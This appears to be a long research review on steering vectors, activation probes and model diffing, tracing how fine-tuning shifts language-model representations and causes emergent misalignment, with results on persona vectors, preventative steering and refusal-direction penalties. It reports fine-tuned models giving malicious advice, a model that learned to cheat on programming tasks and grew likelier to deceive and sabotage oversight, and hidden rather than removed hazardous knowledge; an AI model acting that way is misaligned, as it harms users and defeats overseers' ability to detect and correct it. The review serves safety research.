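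Adding a steering vector with a small multiplier may not change the output, but a large multiplier can push activations outside the range that later layers normally handle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that in the original experiments with contrastive activation addition, very large multipliers made text less fluent, and vectors lost much of their effect at layers far from the ones they were extracted from.

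### Why detection doesn't guarantee correction

A probe can predict a behaviour from anything that varies with it. It may detect a correlate, such as the style of prompts that tend to elicit false answers. It may also detect an effect of the mistake, since a model's activations may reflect a wrong answer once the model has computed it. Editing those activations afterwards won't undo the computation that produced the answer.

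Even a probe that reads the concept itself may be a poor steering direction. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is $c+L$, where $c$ is the concept and $L$ is the length of the prompt, and the second coordinate is $L$. If prompts with and without the concept have the same average length, the difference of means is $(1,0)$. But the best probe is $(1,-1)$, because subtracting the second coordinate from the first leaves exactly $c$. Steering along $(1,-1)$ would strengthen the concept but also lower the prompt length represented in the activation that later layers receive.

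Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how much this matters in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared directions of the form

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu^+-\mu^-)$$

Here $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance, which describes how activations vary when the concept stays the same. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that corrects for this variation, as the best probe did in the example. A very large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference of means.

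A larger push usually has a larger effect, so they sized the pushes to give each direction the same side effect, measured as the change in the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means had only 0.60 to 0.89. But the directions that steered best were closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe changed answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of means did.

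In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best probing directions were, though the size of the gap varied. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering.

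The same study tested whether steering could get models to admit ignorance on factual questions. With side effects held to a small level, set separately for each model, steering raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points on wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points on wrong answers they repeated confidently. Steering rarely produced the right answer, even on questions that a model sometimes answered correctly.

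Choosing the difference of means doesn't always help either. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) used it as both probe and steering vector in diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising partly masked text. In six such models, projections onto the direction distinguished working from failing programs, with peak AUCs of roughly 0.68 to 0.82. The signal persisted when the programs differed only by a small change, such as replacing "<" with "<=", so it did not just reflect style.

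Steering then failed to improve the code. One of the models, DiffuCoder, solved 43.3% of problems without steering and an average of 42.9% when steered in random directions. Steering it in the "correct" direction lowered this to 38.8%, and steering it the opposite way lowered it to 29.8%. In a second test of 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without steering, 14 when steered in the "correct" direction and 5 when steered the opposite way.

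Miglani and colleagues suggest that programs labelled as failing need different repairs. One might need a different loop condition and another a new algorithm, and a single vector can't supply both. It is less surprising that the negative push made programs worse, because breaking a program doesn't require knowing what is wrong with it. Their tests were small, but they show that a direction may reliably make behaviour worse and still be unable to improve it, so the effect of the negative push can't validate a correction.

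### Reliability across inputs

A vector can also work on average but fail on individual inputs. Tan and colleagues built vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, covering traits such as sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards. For each question, they varied the vector's strength and measured how fast the model's preference for the target answer rose. In several datasets, the preference moved the wrong way for nearly half the questions.

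Part of the variation came from the answer format. In some datasets the model was easier to steer when the target answer was "A", and in others when it was "B", even though the training examples had equal numbers of each. How well steering worked also depended more on the dataset than on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models.

Tan and colleagues found that vectors that worked on the original prompts mostly still worked when they added instructions to encourage or discourage the behaviour. The vectors tended to transfer less well when those instructions changed how the unsteered model behaved, though the relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46). This is inconvenient for correcting drift, because a vector extracted from the reference model may be less effective after behaviour has changed, when it would be most useful.

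Braun looked for the cause in 36 of these datasets, using Llama 2 7B. Steering moved the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of all test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering tended to be more reliable when the individual differences $a_i^+-a_i^-$ pointed in similar directions. If they all pointed the same way, their average would be as long as a typical difference. A typical difference was about twice as long as the average vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable, where much of the differences cancelled out in the averaging. Steering also worked better when positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector.

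Developers can check both properties before they apply a vector. Better prompts may not fix a vector that fails the check, since Braun tried seven ways of eliciting the behaviours and none was consistently best. Both studies scored the model's preference between two answer tokens, so the failure rates may differ in free-form text.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Braun's seven kinds of prompt produced quite different vectors for the same behaviour. The vectors' cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones, but their average effects were similar. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is expected because behaviour doesn't determine a unique steering vector.

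For a small edit $v$, the change in the model's output scores is approximately $Jv$. The matrix $J$, the Jacobian, records how strongly each output responds to each entry of the activation. Some vectors $v_0$ have no effect on the output, so $Jv_0=0$, and therefore

$$J(v+v_0)=Jv+Jv_0=Jv$$

Adding any multiple of $v_0$ gives another vector with the same effect, so there are infinitely many. The set of such vectors can also have many dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that, of the thousands of dimensions at the chosen layer of each model, only 57 in Llama 3.1 8B and 139 in Qwen 2.5 3B substantially affect the output.

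They tested the idea with vectors for formality, politeness and humour. They added a random perpendicular vector to each one, then compared the generated texts using scores based on word lists and stylistic features. Average scores hardly differed. Steering with the random perpendicular vector alone achieved 95 to 100% of the original vector's score.

That last figure is hard to interpret. A vector that has no effect on the output when added to $v$ should also have no effect alone, so the theory doesn't predict that it would steer as well as $v$. Perhaps neither vector changed the scores much. Venkatesh and Kurapath had also expected scores for individual outputs to correlate strongly, but the correlations were only −0.03 to 0.41. In Sadeghi and Becker's results, by contrast, a random direction, which in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given vector, steered much less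 well than the difference of means. At an equal side effect, it raised "I don't know" answers on inconsistent errors by 1 to 9 points, compared with 18 to 44 for the difference of means.

The mathematical argument doesn't depend on this experiment, but it is exact only for a linear approximation. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, so two vectors that are interchangeable on one prompt may have different effects on another. Braun's prompts and the distinct refusal directions that have similar effects provide better empirical support.

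Venkatesh and Kurapath list four assumptions that would each make a unique direction recoverable, apart from its scale:

- The underlying traits vary independently, don't follow a bell curve, and combine linearly in the activation. Independent component analysis, a statistical method for separating mixed signals, can then recover their directions.
- The true vector is sparse, meaning that only a few of its entries differ from zero, and researchers observe its effect on enough outputs.
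- Researchers observe the same trait in several settings where accidental correlations change but the real signal stays the same.
- The vectors at different layers are related by a known or estimable transformation, so each layer constrains the others.

They did not test whether these conditions hold in practice. Sparsity is doubtful in the raw residual stream because the stream has no preferred axes, and a vector that is sparse in one coordinate system usually isn't sparse in another. Comparing several settings is easier, since researchers can extract vectors from different prompts and keep only what they have in common.

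### Can a direction be the cause of drift?

Subtracting a steering vector can restore a model's behaviour without reversing the change that fine-tuning made to its activations. Suppose that a model's output depends only on the first coordinate of an activation, and that fine-tuning moves the activation from a reference value of $(5,5)$ to $(8,5)$, a change of $(3,0)$. Subtracting a steering vector of $(3,4)$ gives $(5,1)$. This restores the original behaviour, but the activation is now 4 units from the reference, up from 3 before the subtraction.

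A successful correction shows that a vector can counteract the change in behaviour, but not that training moved the activations along that vector. To support the claim that training did so, researchers would need to measure the movement and show that reversing it restores the behaviour on varied prompts, while equally disruptive edits in other directions do not. Even then, the cause of the drift would be the training data or the conversation, and the direction would describe how that cause changed the model's behaviour.

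The abstract of *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* extends the concern to monitoring, and warns that a direction may mix a stable signal with accidental correlations. The paper's experiments did not include a drift monitor, but the example shows how one could mislead. A monitor that projects onto $(0.6,0.8)$ would read 7 for the reference, 8.8 after fine-tuning and 3.8 after the correction. Its reading would be further from the reference after the correction than before it, even though the behaviour had returned to normal.

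## 2023 to 2026: tracing what fine-tuning moves inside a model

Researchers can restore a model's behaviour without learning what training changed. To find out, they run the same inputs through the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the activations. Interest in these comparisons grew after behavioural tests in 2023 showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data are harmless.

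### Ordinary data and harmful embedding drift

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5 for harm. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2. Fine-tuning on Dolly was slightly less damaging.

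Mixing safety examples into the Alpaca data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with it. They tested only the models' replies, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

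Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, looked inside the model. They trained Llama 2 7B to respond safely to harmful prompts, then fine-tuned it on a sentiment-classification task mixed with varying shares of harmful examples. For each safety example $x$, they measured how far the output of each attention layer had moved:

$$\lVert h_{\text{after}}(x)-h_{\text{before}}(x)\rVert_2$$

As the share of harmful examples increased, the activations moved further and the model's answers became more harmful. Huang and colleagues called this movement *harmful embedding drift*. Accuracy on the sentiment task hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that task would have missed the problem.

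Huang and colleagues explain the drift by noting that if fine-tuning changes a weight matrix from $W$ to $W+\Delta W$, its output for the same input $x$ changes from $Wx$ to $Wx+\Delta Wx$. This also holds for harmless training, so it explains why activations move but not why harmful data move them further. The experiment also did not establish that drift causes the harmful answers, since a larger share of harmful data could produce both separately. Huang and colleagues call the causal link a conjecture in their analysis but state it as a finding in their introduction. Their distance measure also counts rotations as drift, though rotations need not affect behaviour.

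The two studies found different effects from harmless data. In Huang and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning without harmful examples did not effectively break safety training on any of three datasets. The tasks may explain the difference, because sentiment classification needs only a short label, whereas Alpaca trains a model to comply with many kinds of requests. Qi and colleagues also started from finished chat models, while Huang and colleagues did their own, simpler safety training.

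### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This is an example of *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI. They also produced it by training models on bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct answers in the same subjects did not cause it. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

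Forgetting safety training can't fully explain emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the standard version. They also produced emergent misalignment by using reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than a full example answer, they took this result as a sign that the training drew on something the model already represented.

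Emergent misalignment makes it hard to know what to test. A developer who fine-tunes a model on code would check its code and perhaps its refusals. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (*An Emergent Mirage*, 2026) saw no strong signal when they ran a standard jailbreak benchmark on models with emergent misalignment. The models gave harmful answers to harmless questions but treated harmful requests much as before. No one can list every harmless question in advance, so researchers had good reason to look for the change in the activations instead.

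### OpenAI's comparison method

Comparing models in this way is called *model diffing*. Anthropic explains the name by analogy with the "diff" tool programmers use to review only the lines an update has changed.

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They used text from its pretraining data, on the hypothesis that the important concepts form during pretraining. They then compared the original and fine-tuned models in four steps:

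1. Run both models on the same 44 questions and record each latent's average activation. For latent $j$, the change is $\Delta_j=\bar z_j^{\text{after}}-\bar z_j^{\text{before}}$.
2. Rank the latents by $\Delta_j$, averaged over nine models with obviously wrong training answers, and keep 1,000 candidates that rose the most.
3. Test each candidate by steering. Add its direction to the original model's activations to see whether misalignment appears, and subtract it from the fine-tuned models' activations to see whether misalignment falls. Keep the push weak enough that at most 10% of replies become incoherent.
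4. Interpret the latents with the strongest effects by reading the texts that activate them most.

Steering is needed because a latent's activation can increase without affecting behaviour. The latent with the strongest effect on misalignment ranked only tenth by increase in activation. It was most active on speech by morally questionable characters and was also active on role-play jailbreaks, so Wang and colleagues named it the *toxic persona* latent. When they added its direction to the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character.

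Several of the other nine latents that had strong effects were related to sarcasm. Different latents influenced different behaviours. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a satire latent did produce factual errors. The fine-tuned models also misbehaved in different ways depending on their training data, and no model's behaviour matched the effect of any single latent.

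Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to represent many kinds of character during pretraining. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character, which makes such advice more likely but also affects answers on other subjects. Some of the reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. The steering results support this account better than a successful correction alone would, because the latent became more active during fine-tuning and steering it changed behaviour in both directions. Still, these results show only that the latent can produce misalignment, and the fine-tuned models may depend on other changes too.

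### The toxic persona latent as a detector

The increase in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This result makes the detector look better than it is, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the latent partly for its behaviour in nine of the same misaligned models.

In a more informative test, researchers trained separate models on 6,000 examples each, varying the mix of good and bad data. The latent's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code.

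The latent therefore responded to a smaller share of bad data than the behavioural test did, but this doesn't show that it would give warning earlier in a training run. At 5%, the model might have been misbehaving too rarely for 44 questions to reveal, or the latent might respond to bad data that does no wider harm. Either would be a reason to inspect the training data. But to set a detection threshold, a developer would also need to know how often the latent rises after ordinary fine-tuning.

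In one case, the latent was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, even though the model scored 0% for misalignment on the main test. Other tests found that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour they were looking for. To check how much this mattered, they ranked the latents again using only the fine-tuning data, without the questions that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. But someone would then have to recognise that these latents matter, because the steering step needs a known behaviour to measure. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a short, narrow fine-tune with obvious effects is an easy case. Longer training might change the representations so much that the original autoencoder no longer suits them.

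### Re-alignment by further training

Wang and colleagues found that more fine-tuning could quickly remove emergent misalignment. They took the model trained on insecure code and trained it for 35 more steps, with four examples per step, on either secure code or correct health advice. Secure code left a misalignment rate of 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous reply. Health advice left a rate of 0.5%, even though the advice was unrelated to the original training data.

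The model repaired with health advice went on to write insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another subject mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading, while data from the same subject does more to reverse the original training. On a wider set of tests, some harmful behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

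Rao and colleagues questioned how robust such recoveries are. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and tested it with eight harmless questions. Risky advice caused emergent misalignment. Safe advice then appeared to remove it within 40 examples, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice did make the model misaligned again, so its apparent immunity had depended on the length difference. The effect on re-alignment is less clear, because the abstract says that rapid re-alignment largely disappears once lengths match, but the caption to the matched results describes re-alignment soon after. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so 40 long examples may amount to more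 training than 40 short ones.

These results come from one model and don't overturn OpenAI's, which used different data. But they mean that a test of re-alignment should match the lengths of the good and bad answers, and should check whether training on a little more bad data undoes it.

Rao and colleagues also tested a proposed early sign of misalignment, a sudden turn in the path of the LoRA weights during training. If $v_t$ is a LoRA vector at step $t$, they calculated

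$$c_t=\cos(v_{t-5}-v_t,\;v_{t+5}-v_t)$$

This measure equals −1 when the weights move in a straight line and +1 when they reverse direction. It spiked at about step 200 in the first round of risky training but not in later rounds. Such turns did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

### Shared directions and shared attention heads

There is some evidence that a detector built on one fine-tuned model could also work on others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) describes 2025 work by Soligo and colleagues, who found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5. A direction from one version could suppress misaligned behaviour in another.

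Two models can share a direction and still produce it through different computations. Haseeb and Tahir therefore looked for the attention heads that produce the misalignment direction in three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they had trained on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this turned the original's activations towards that direction.

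Three heads ranked in the top five for all three models, out of 368 candidates. If the rankings were unrelated, even one such head would be very unlikely. To see whether the heads mattered for behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five with those of the original model:

| Training data | Misaligned replies, no edit | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
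|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The replies did not become less coherent. Misalignment remained in all three models, though, so other components must contribute to it.

They then swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between the fine-tuned models. Let $S$ be a model's preference for a misaligned answer over an aligned one. The share of the heads' effect that a donor model's outputs could reproduce is

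$$\mathcal R=\frac{S_{\text{donor}}-S_{\text{original}}}{S_{\text{own}}-S_{\text{original}}}$$

where the subscripts say whose head outputs the model is using. A value of 1 means that the donor's heads had as much effect as the model's own. The averages ranged from 0.59 to 1.19, so the heads were partly interchangeable.

Haseeb and Tahir also fine-tuned a model on harmless medical advice. Replacing the same five heads as in the harmful medical model barely changed this model's preferences, so it is less likely that these heads merely respond to any fine-tuning. Their results suggest that fine-tunes of one model share a mechanism, but the table is based on only nine questions, with 16 replies to each.

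### Transfer between model families

In June 2026 Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a misalignment direction could also transfer between model families. Syed fine-tuned four small models on the same insecure code and gave each one 115 prompts that did not ask for code. The direction $v$ was the difference of means between the fine-tuned and original models at the last layer, so subtracting it returns the fine-tuned model's mean activation there to its original value. The table gives the number of replies that contained code or references to insecure programming:

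| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with $v$ subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 | 70 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 83 | 32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 49 | 28 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 4 | 55 | 17 |

Syed reports these reductions as 21 to 51 points, where each point is one reply out of 115, so they equal about 18 to 44 percentage points. The measure includes unwanted code whether or not it is harmful and excludes malicious advice in plain English, so it covers only one symptom of emergent misalignment. All four models still produced much more code than before fine-tuning, so correcting the mean did not fully restore their behaviour.

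Most tests suggested that the effect of subtracting $v$ was specific to that direction. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, subtracting a random or perpendicular vector of the same length changed at most two replies. In Gemma, the result depended on which random vector Syed used. Adding $v$ to the original models had little effect. The count rose to 14 in Qwen and did not rise in the others. By contrast, OpenAI's toxic persona latent could both produce and suppress misalignment.

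Projections onto $v$ also distinguished the fine-tuned model's activations from the original's with 99.6% accuracy in every family. This alone shows only that the model has changed, since even harmless training can shift activations. Syed therefore trained a second Qwen model on secure code and reported an accuracy of 50.0% and an effect size of exactly zero. Both are surprisingly low, because training on thousands of examples should shift activations at least slightly. A useful follow-up would confirm that the secure-code training had taken effect and repeat the test on the other three families.

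To transfer a direction between model families, Syed fitted a linear map $W$ from one model's activations to another's on the same prompts, then used $v_{\text{target}}=v_{\text{source}}W$. Six of the 12 pairings reduced the number of replies containing code by 13 to 46, but random or perpendicular vectors of the same length did about as well, so the transferred directions offered no specific correction. In the earlier test, random vectors had almost no effect on the same Llama and Ministral models. The mapped vectors may simply have been longer, since a large enough push in almost any direction can disrupt a behaviour.

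The map may also have been poor. Syed fitted it on only 115 prompts, although each model's activations have more than a thousand dimensions. The failure therefore doesn't rule out a mechanism shared across families, but for now a developer would need to find the direction separately in each family.

### Searching for unknown changes

Unlike most of these methods, the Activation Difference Lens, a technique from 2025, does not start from a known behaviour. It runs the original and fine-tuned models on random web text, subtracts one set of activations from the other at the first few tokens, and uses Patchscope to translate the differences into words. Patchscope interprets an activation by inserting it into a model's processing of another prompt and examining the model's output.

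The method works because narrow fine-tuning often shifts activations in a similar way whatever text the model processes. An AI agent can use this shift to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning without seeing the training data. Broader training may not leave such a clear trace, since varied examples are less likely to push every activation the same way.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project for Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared models neuron by neuron. Each neuron is one unit of an MLP and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so each neuron has a counterpart in the original model, and the comparison needs no separate dictionary.

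Researchers had mostly avoided studying single neurons because many of them respond to unrelated inputs. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), looks at what neurons add to the output rather than what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

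They applied the comparison to models with emergent misalignment, models with hidden triggers, and models that had picked up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, which fits OpenAI's idea that bad data strengthen an existing persona. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

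Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a model could do badly on a test of the knowledge and still have it.

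## 2025 to 2026: holding representations in place during training

Subtracting a vector from a fine-tuned model's activations leaves its altered weights unchanged, and the correction is often incomplete. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to prevent the unwanted change during fine-tuning instead. Some edited the activations while the model trained, so that training would be less likely to build a trait into the weights. Others added a penalty to the training loss for movement along chosen directions. Several of these methods greatly reduced unwanted behaviour with little loss of performance on the task. But some also changed behaviour that no one had targeted, and at least one stopped working when training ran longer.

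### Persona vectors and preventative steering

A *persona vector* is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy. Chen and colleagues introduced the term in 2025, and Lambert points out that their method needs only a written description of the trait to start from. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, followed the same recipe:

1. Prompt a model to show the trait while it answers questions that invite it, then prompt it to show the opposite.
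2. Have another model judge the answers, and discard any that don't fit the instruction.
3. Take the difference of means between the two groups, using the activations at all the answer tokens. This is the persona vector $v$.

*Preventative steering* adds this vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. At one chosen layer, every activation $h$ becomes $h+\epsilon v$, where $\epsilon$ sets the strength. This pushes the model towards a trait that developers want it to avoid, which replaces some of the weight changes that training would otherwise make.

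A simplified example shows how. Let $p$ be an activation's projection onto the trait direction. Suppose that the model starts at $p=2$ and that the training data fit best at 8, so the loss is $(p-8)^2$. Ordinary fine-tuning raises $p$ to 8. If steering adds $s$ to the projection, the loss becomes

$$(p+s-8)^2$$

which is smallest at $p=8-s$. With $s=3$, training raises $p$ only to 5. With $s=6$, the steered model already fits the data, so $p$ stays at 2. With $s=9$, the steered model overshoots, and training lowers $p$ to −1. Once developers remove the vector, the model is left with that value of $p$.

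Grant and colleagues tested this account by measuring the gradient, which gives the direction in which the next training step would push an activation. When they trained Qwen 2.5 7B on malicious answers, the gradient pushed activations further along the "evil" persona vector, but adding that vector reversed the push. The push also reversed for five other traits and in three other models.

The defence also reduced evil behaviour. A judge model scored answers from 0 to 100 for evil, and the fine-tuned model averaged 91.7 without steering and 33.3 with it. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95%, so the protection depended on the vector's direction. When a model that was already evil was trained further on the same data, its score ended 61 points lower with steering than without it, as expected from the overshoot in the example.

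The example is only part of the explanation, though. When Grant and colleagues removed the gradient's component along the trait direction, preventative steering still protected the model, but less well. Larger shifts in the gradient also did not reliably lead to stronger protection across the traits and models they tested.

Steering also interfered with harmless learning. Grant and colleagues wrote all the malicious answers in capital letters, a habit that a selective defence should let the model learn. Without steering, 99.4% of the model's text on new questions was in capitals, compared with 50.8% at a steering strength of $\epsilon=2$. Strengths of 3 or more blocked the evil trait almost completely but also blocked the capitals.

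### Whether trait directions last

Preventative steering uses a vector from the starting model throughout training, so the vector has to keep its effect as the weights change. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested whether vectors do this over a much longer period than a fine-tune. They extracted vectors for four traits from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and used them to steer later versions.

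Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and may have existed earlier, since the method only works once a model can write coherent text. Traits developed at different rates. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector still barely worked at the end of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model, and the team saw a similar pattern in another model, Apertus-8B.

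The directions still moved a long way. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. If $u$ is an early unit vector and $w$ the final one, then

$$u=0.3\,w+0.95\,w_\perp$$

where $w_\perp$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $w$. A push of 10 units along $u$ moves an activation 3 units along $w$, which may be enough to change behaviour, but also 9.5 units in other directions. Steering can therefore survive a change that would badly distort a monitor, because a projection onto $u$ depends mostly on things other than the final trait direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested steering only. Most of the movement also came early in pretraining, so a short fine-tune may turn these directions much less.

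### The November 2026 audit

Chen and Arditi had recommended preventative steering because it preserved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested whether it also preserved refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts) while steering with the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They then ran each model on three safety tests, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest, which measure how often or how fully a model complies with harmful requests.

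MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the strength increased, and the answers stayed coherent. Refusals changed much more. The table gives the share of HarmBench attacks that succeeded, and how strongly the trait remained at strength 3:

| Model | Hallucination: attacks succeeding, strength 0 to 3 | Hallucination remaining | Sycophancy: attacks succeeding, strength 0 to 3 | Sycophancy remaining |
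|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% to 22.0% | 94.6% | 8.2% to 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% to 4.4% | 77.3% | 20% to 14% | 59.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% to 6.3% | 70.0% | 48% to 48% | 76.4% |

The hallucination vector was poor at preventing hallucination but had a large effect on refusals. Most of that effect appeared at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96% in every model. Perhaps training on made-up answers teaches a model to answer everything, and the vector captures some of that willingness as well as the tendency to make things up.

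Strength 0 in this audit means a model that Tang and colleagues had already fine-tuned on the trait data without steering. They did not run the safety tests on the original chat models, so their results don't establish whether the steered models ended up safer or less safe than before any fine-tuning. Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 72.3% of attacks after training on hallucination data but with only 20% after training on sycophancy data, so the hallucination data probably caused much of the 72.3%. Steering may have prevented some of that damage.

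For sycophancy, steering appeared to help, do nothing or do harm, depending on the test. In Llama, HarmBench attacks succeeded slightly more often, while compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the HarmBench result did not change, the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, and unsafe compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run without confidence intervals, so the small differences may be noise. The fall in attack success with the hallucination vector is less likely to be noise, since it was at least 39 points in all three models.

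### Constraining the refusal direction

Developers can penalise movement along a direction they want to preserve, rather than adding a vector. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) first checked whether ordinary fine-tuning disturbs the refusal direction. They fine-tuned three chat models on reasoning problems and everyday dialogue, extracted the direction again at several points, and measured its cosine similarity with the original. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first pass through the data, and the drift was strong in the layers nearest the output.

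Their method, ProCon, records each training token's projection onto the original refusal direction before fine-tuning starts. Let $z_0$ be that projection and $z_t$ the projection at training step $t$. The new loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\sum_{\text{layers, tokens}}|z_t-z_0|$$

A low $\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2 reduced the safety damage without hurting the task. An $\alpha$ of 1 or 2 protected refusals better but reduced what the model learned. Because the drift was sharpest at the start, Du and colleagues then tried a strong penalty early in training, followed by ordinary fine-tuning with no penalty. They also tried adding 1,000 safety examples. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

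| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Weak penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong penalty at the start | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong penalty at the start, plus safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within one point of ordinary fine-tuning in every case. When Du and colleagues added 100 examples of obeying malicious requests to Llama 2's training data, attack success was 67.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and 15.2% with the early penalty and safety examples.

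The safety examples alone account for part of the improvement, cutting attack success in Llama 2 from 61.2% to 35.3%. In Llama 3, ProCon reached 9.2%, close to the 11.0% that SWAT reached with the same examples. SWAT is an existing method that shifts more of the early learning onto parts of the model whose changes do less harm to safety. Combining the examples with the penalty makes sense because ordinary training data contain few harmful requests, so without safety examples the penalty hardly constrains how the model represents such requests.

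Du and colleagues take these results as evidence that drift in the refusal direction causes the loss of safety. The penalty reduced the drift, and attacks succeeded less often. But any penalty on the activations may also make fine-tuning change the model less overall, which would itself limit the damage. Testing an equally strong penalty on random directions would help distinguish the two explanations.

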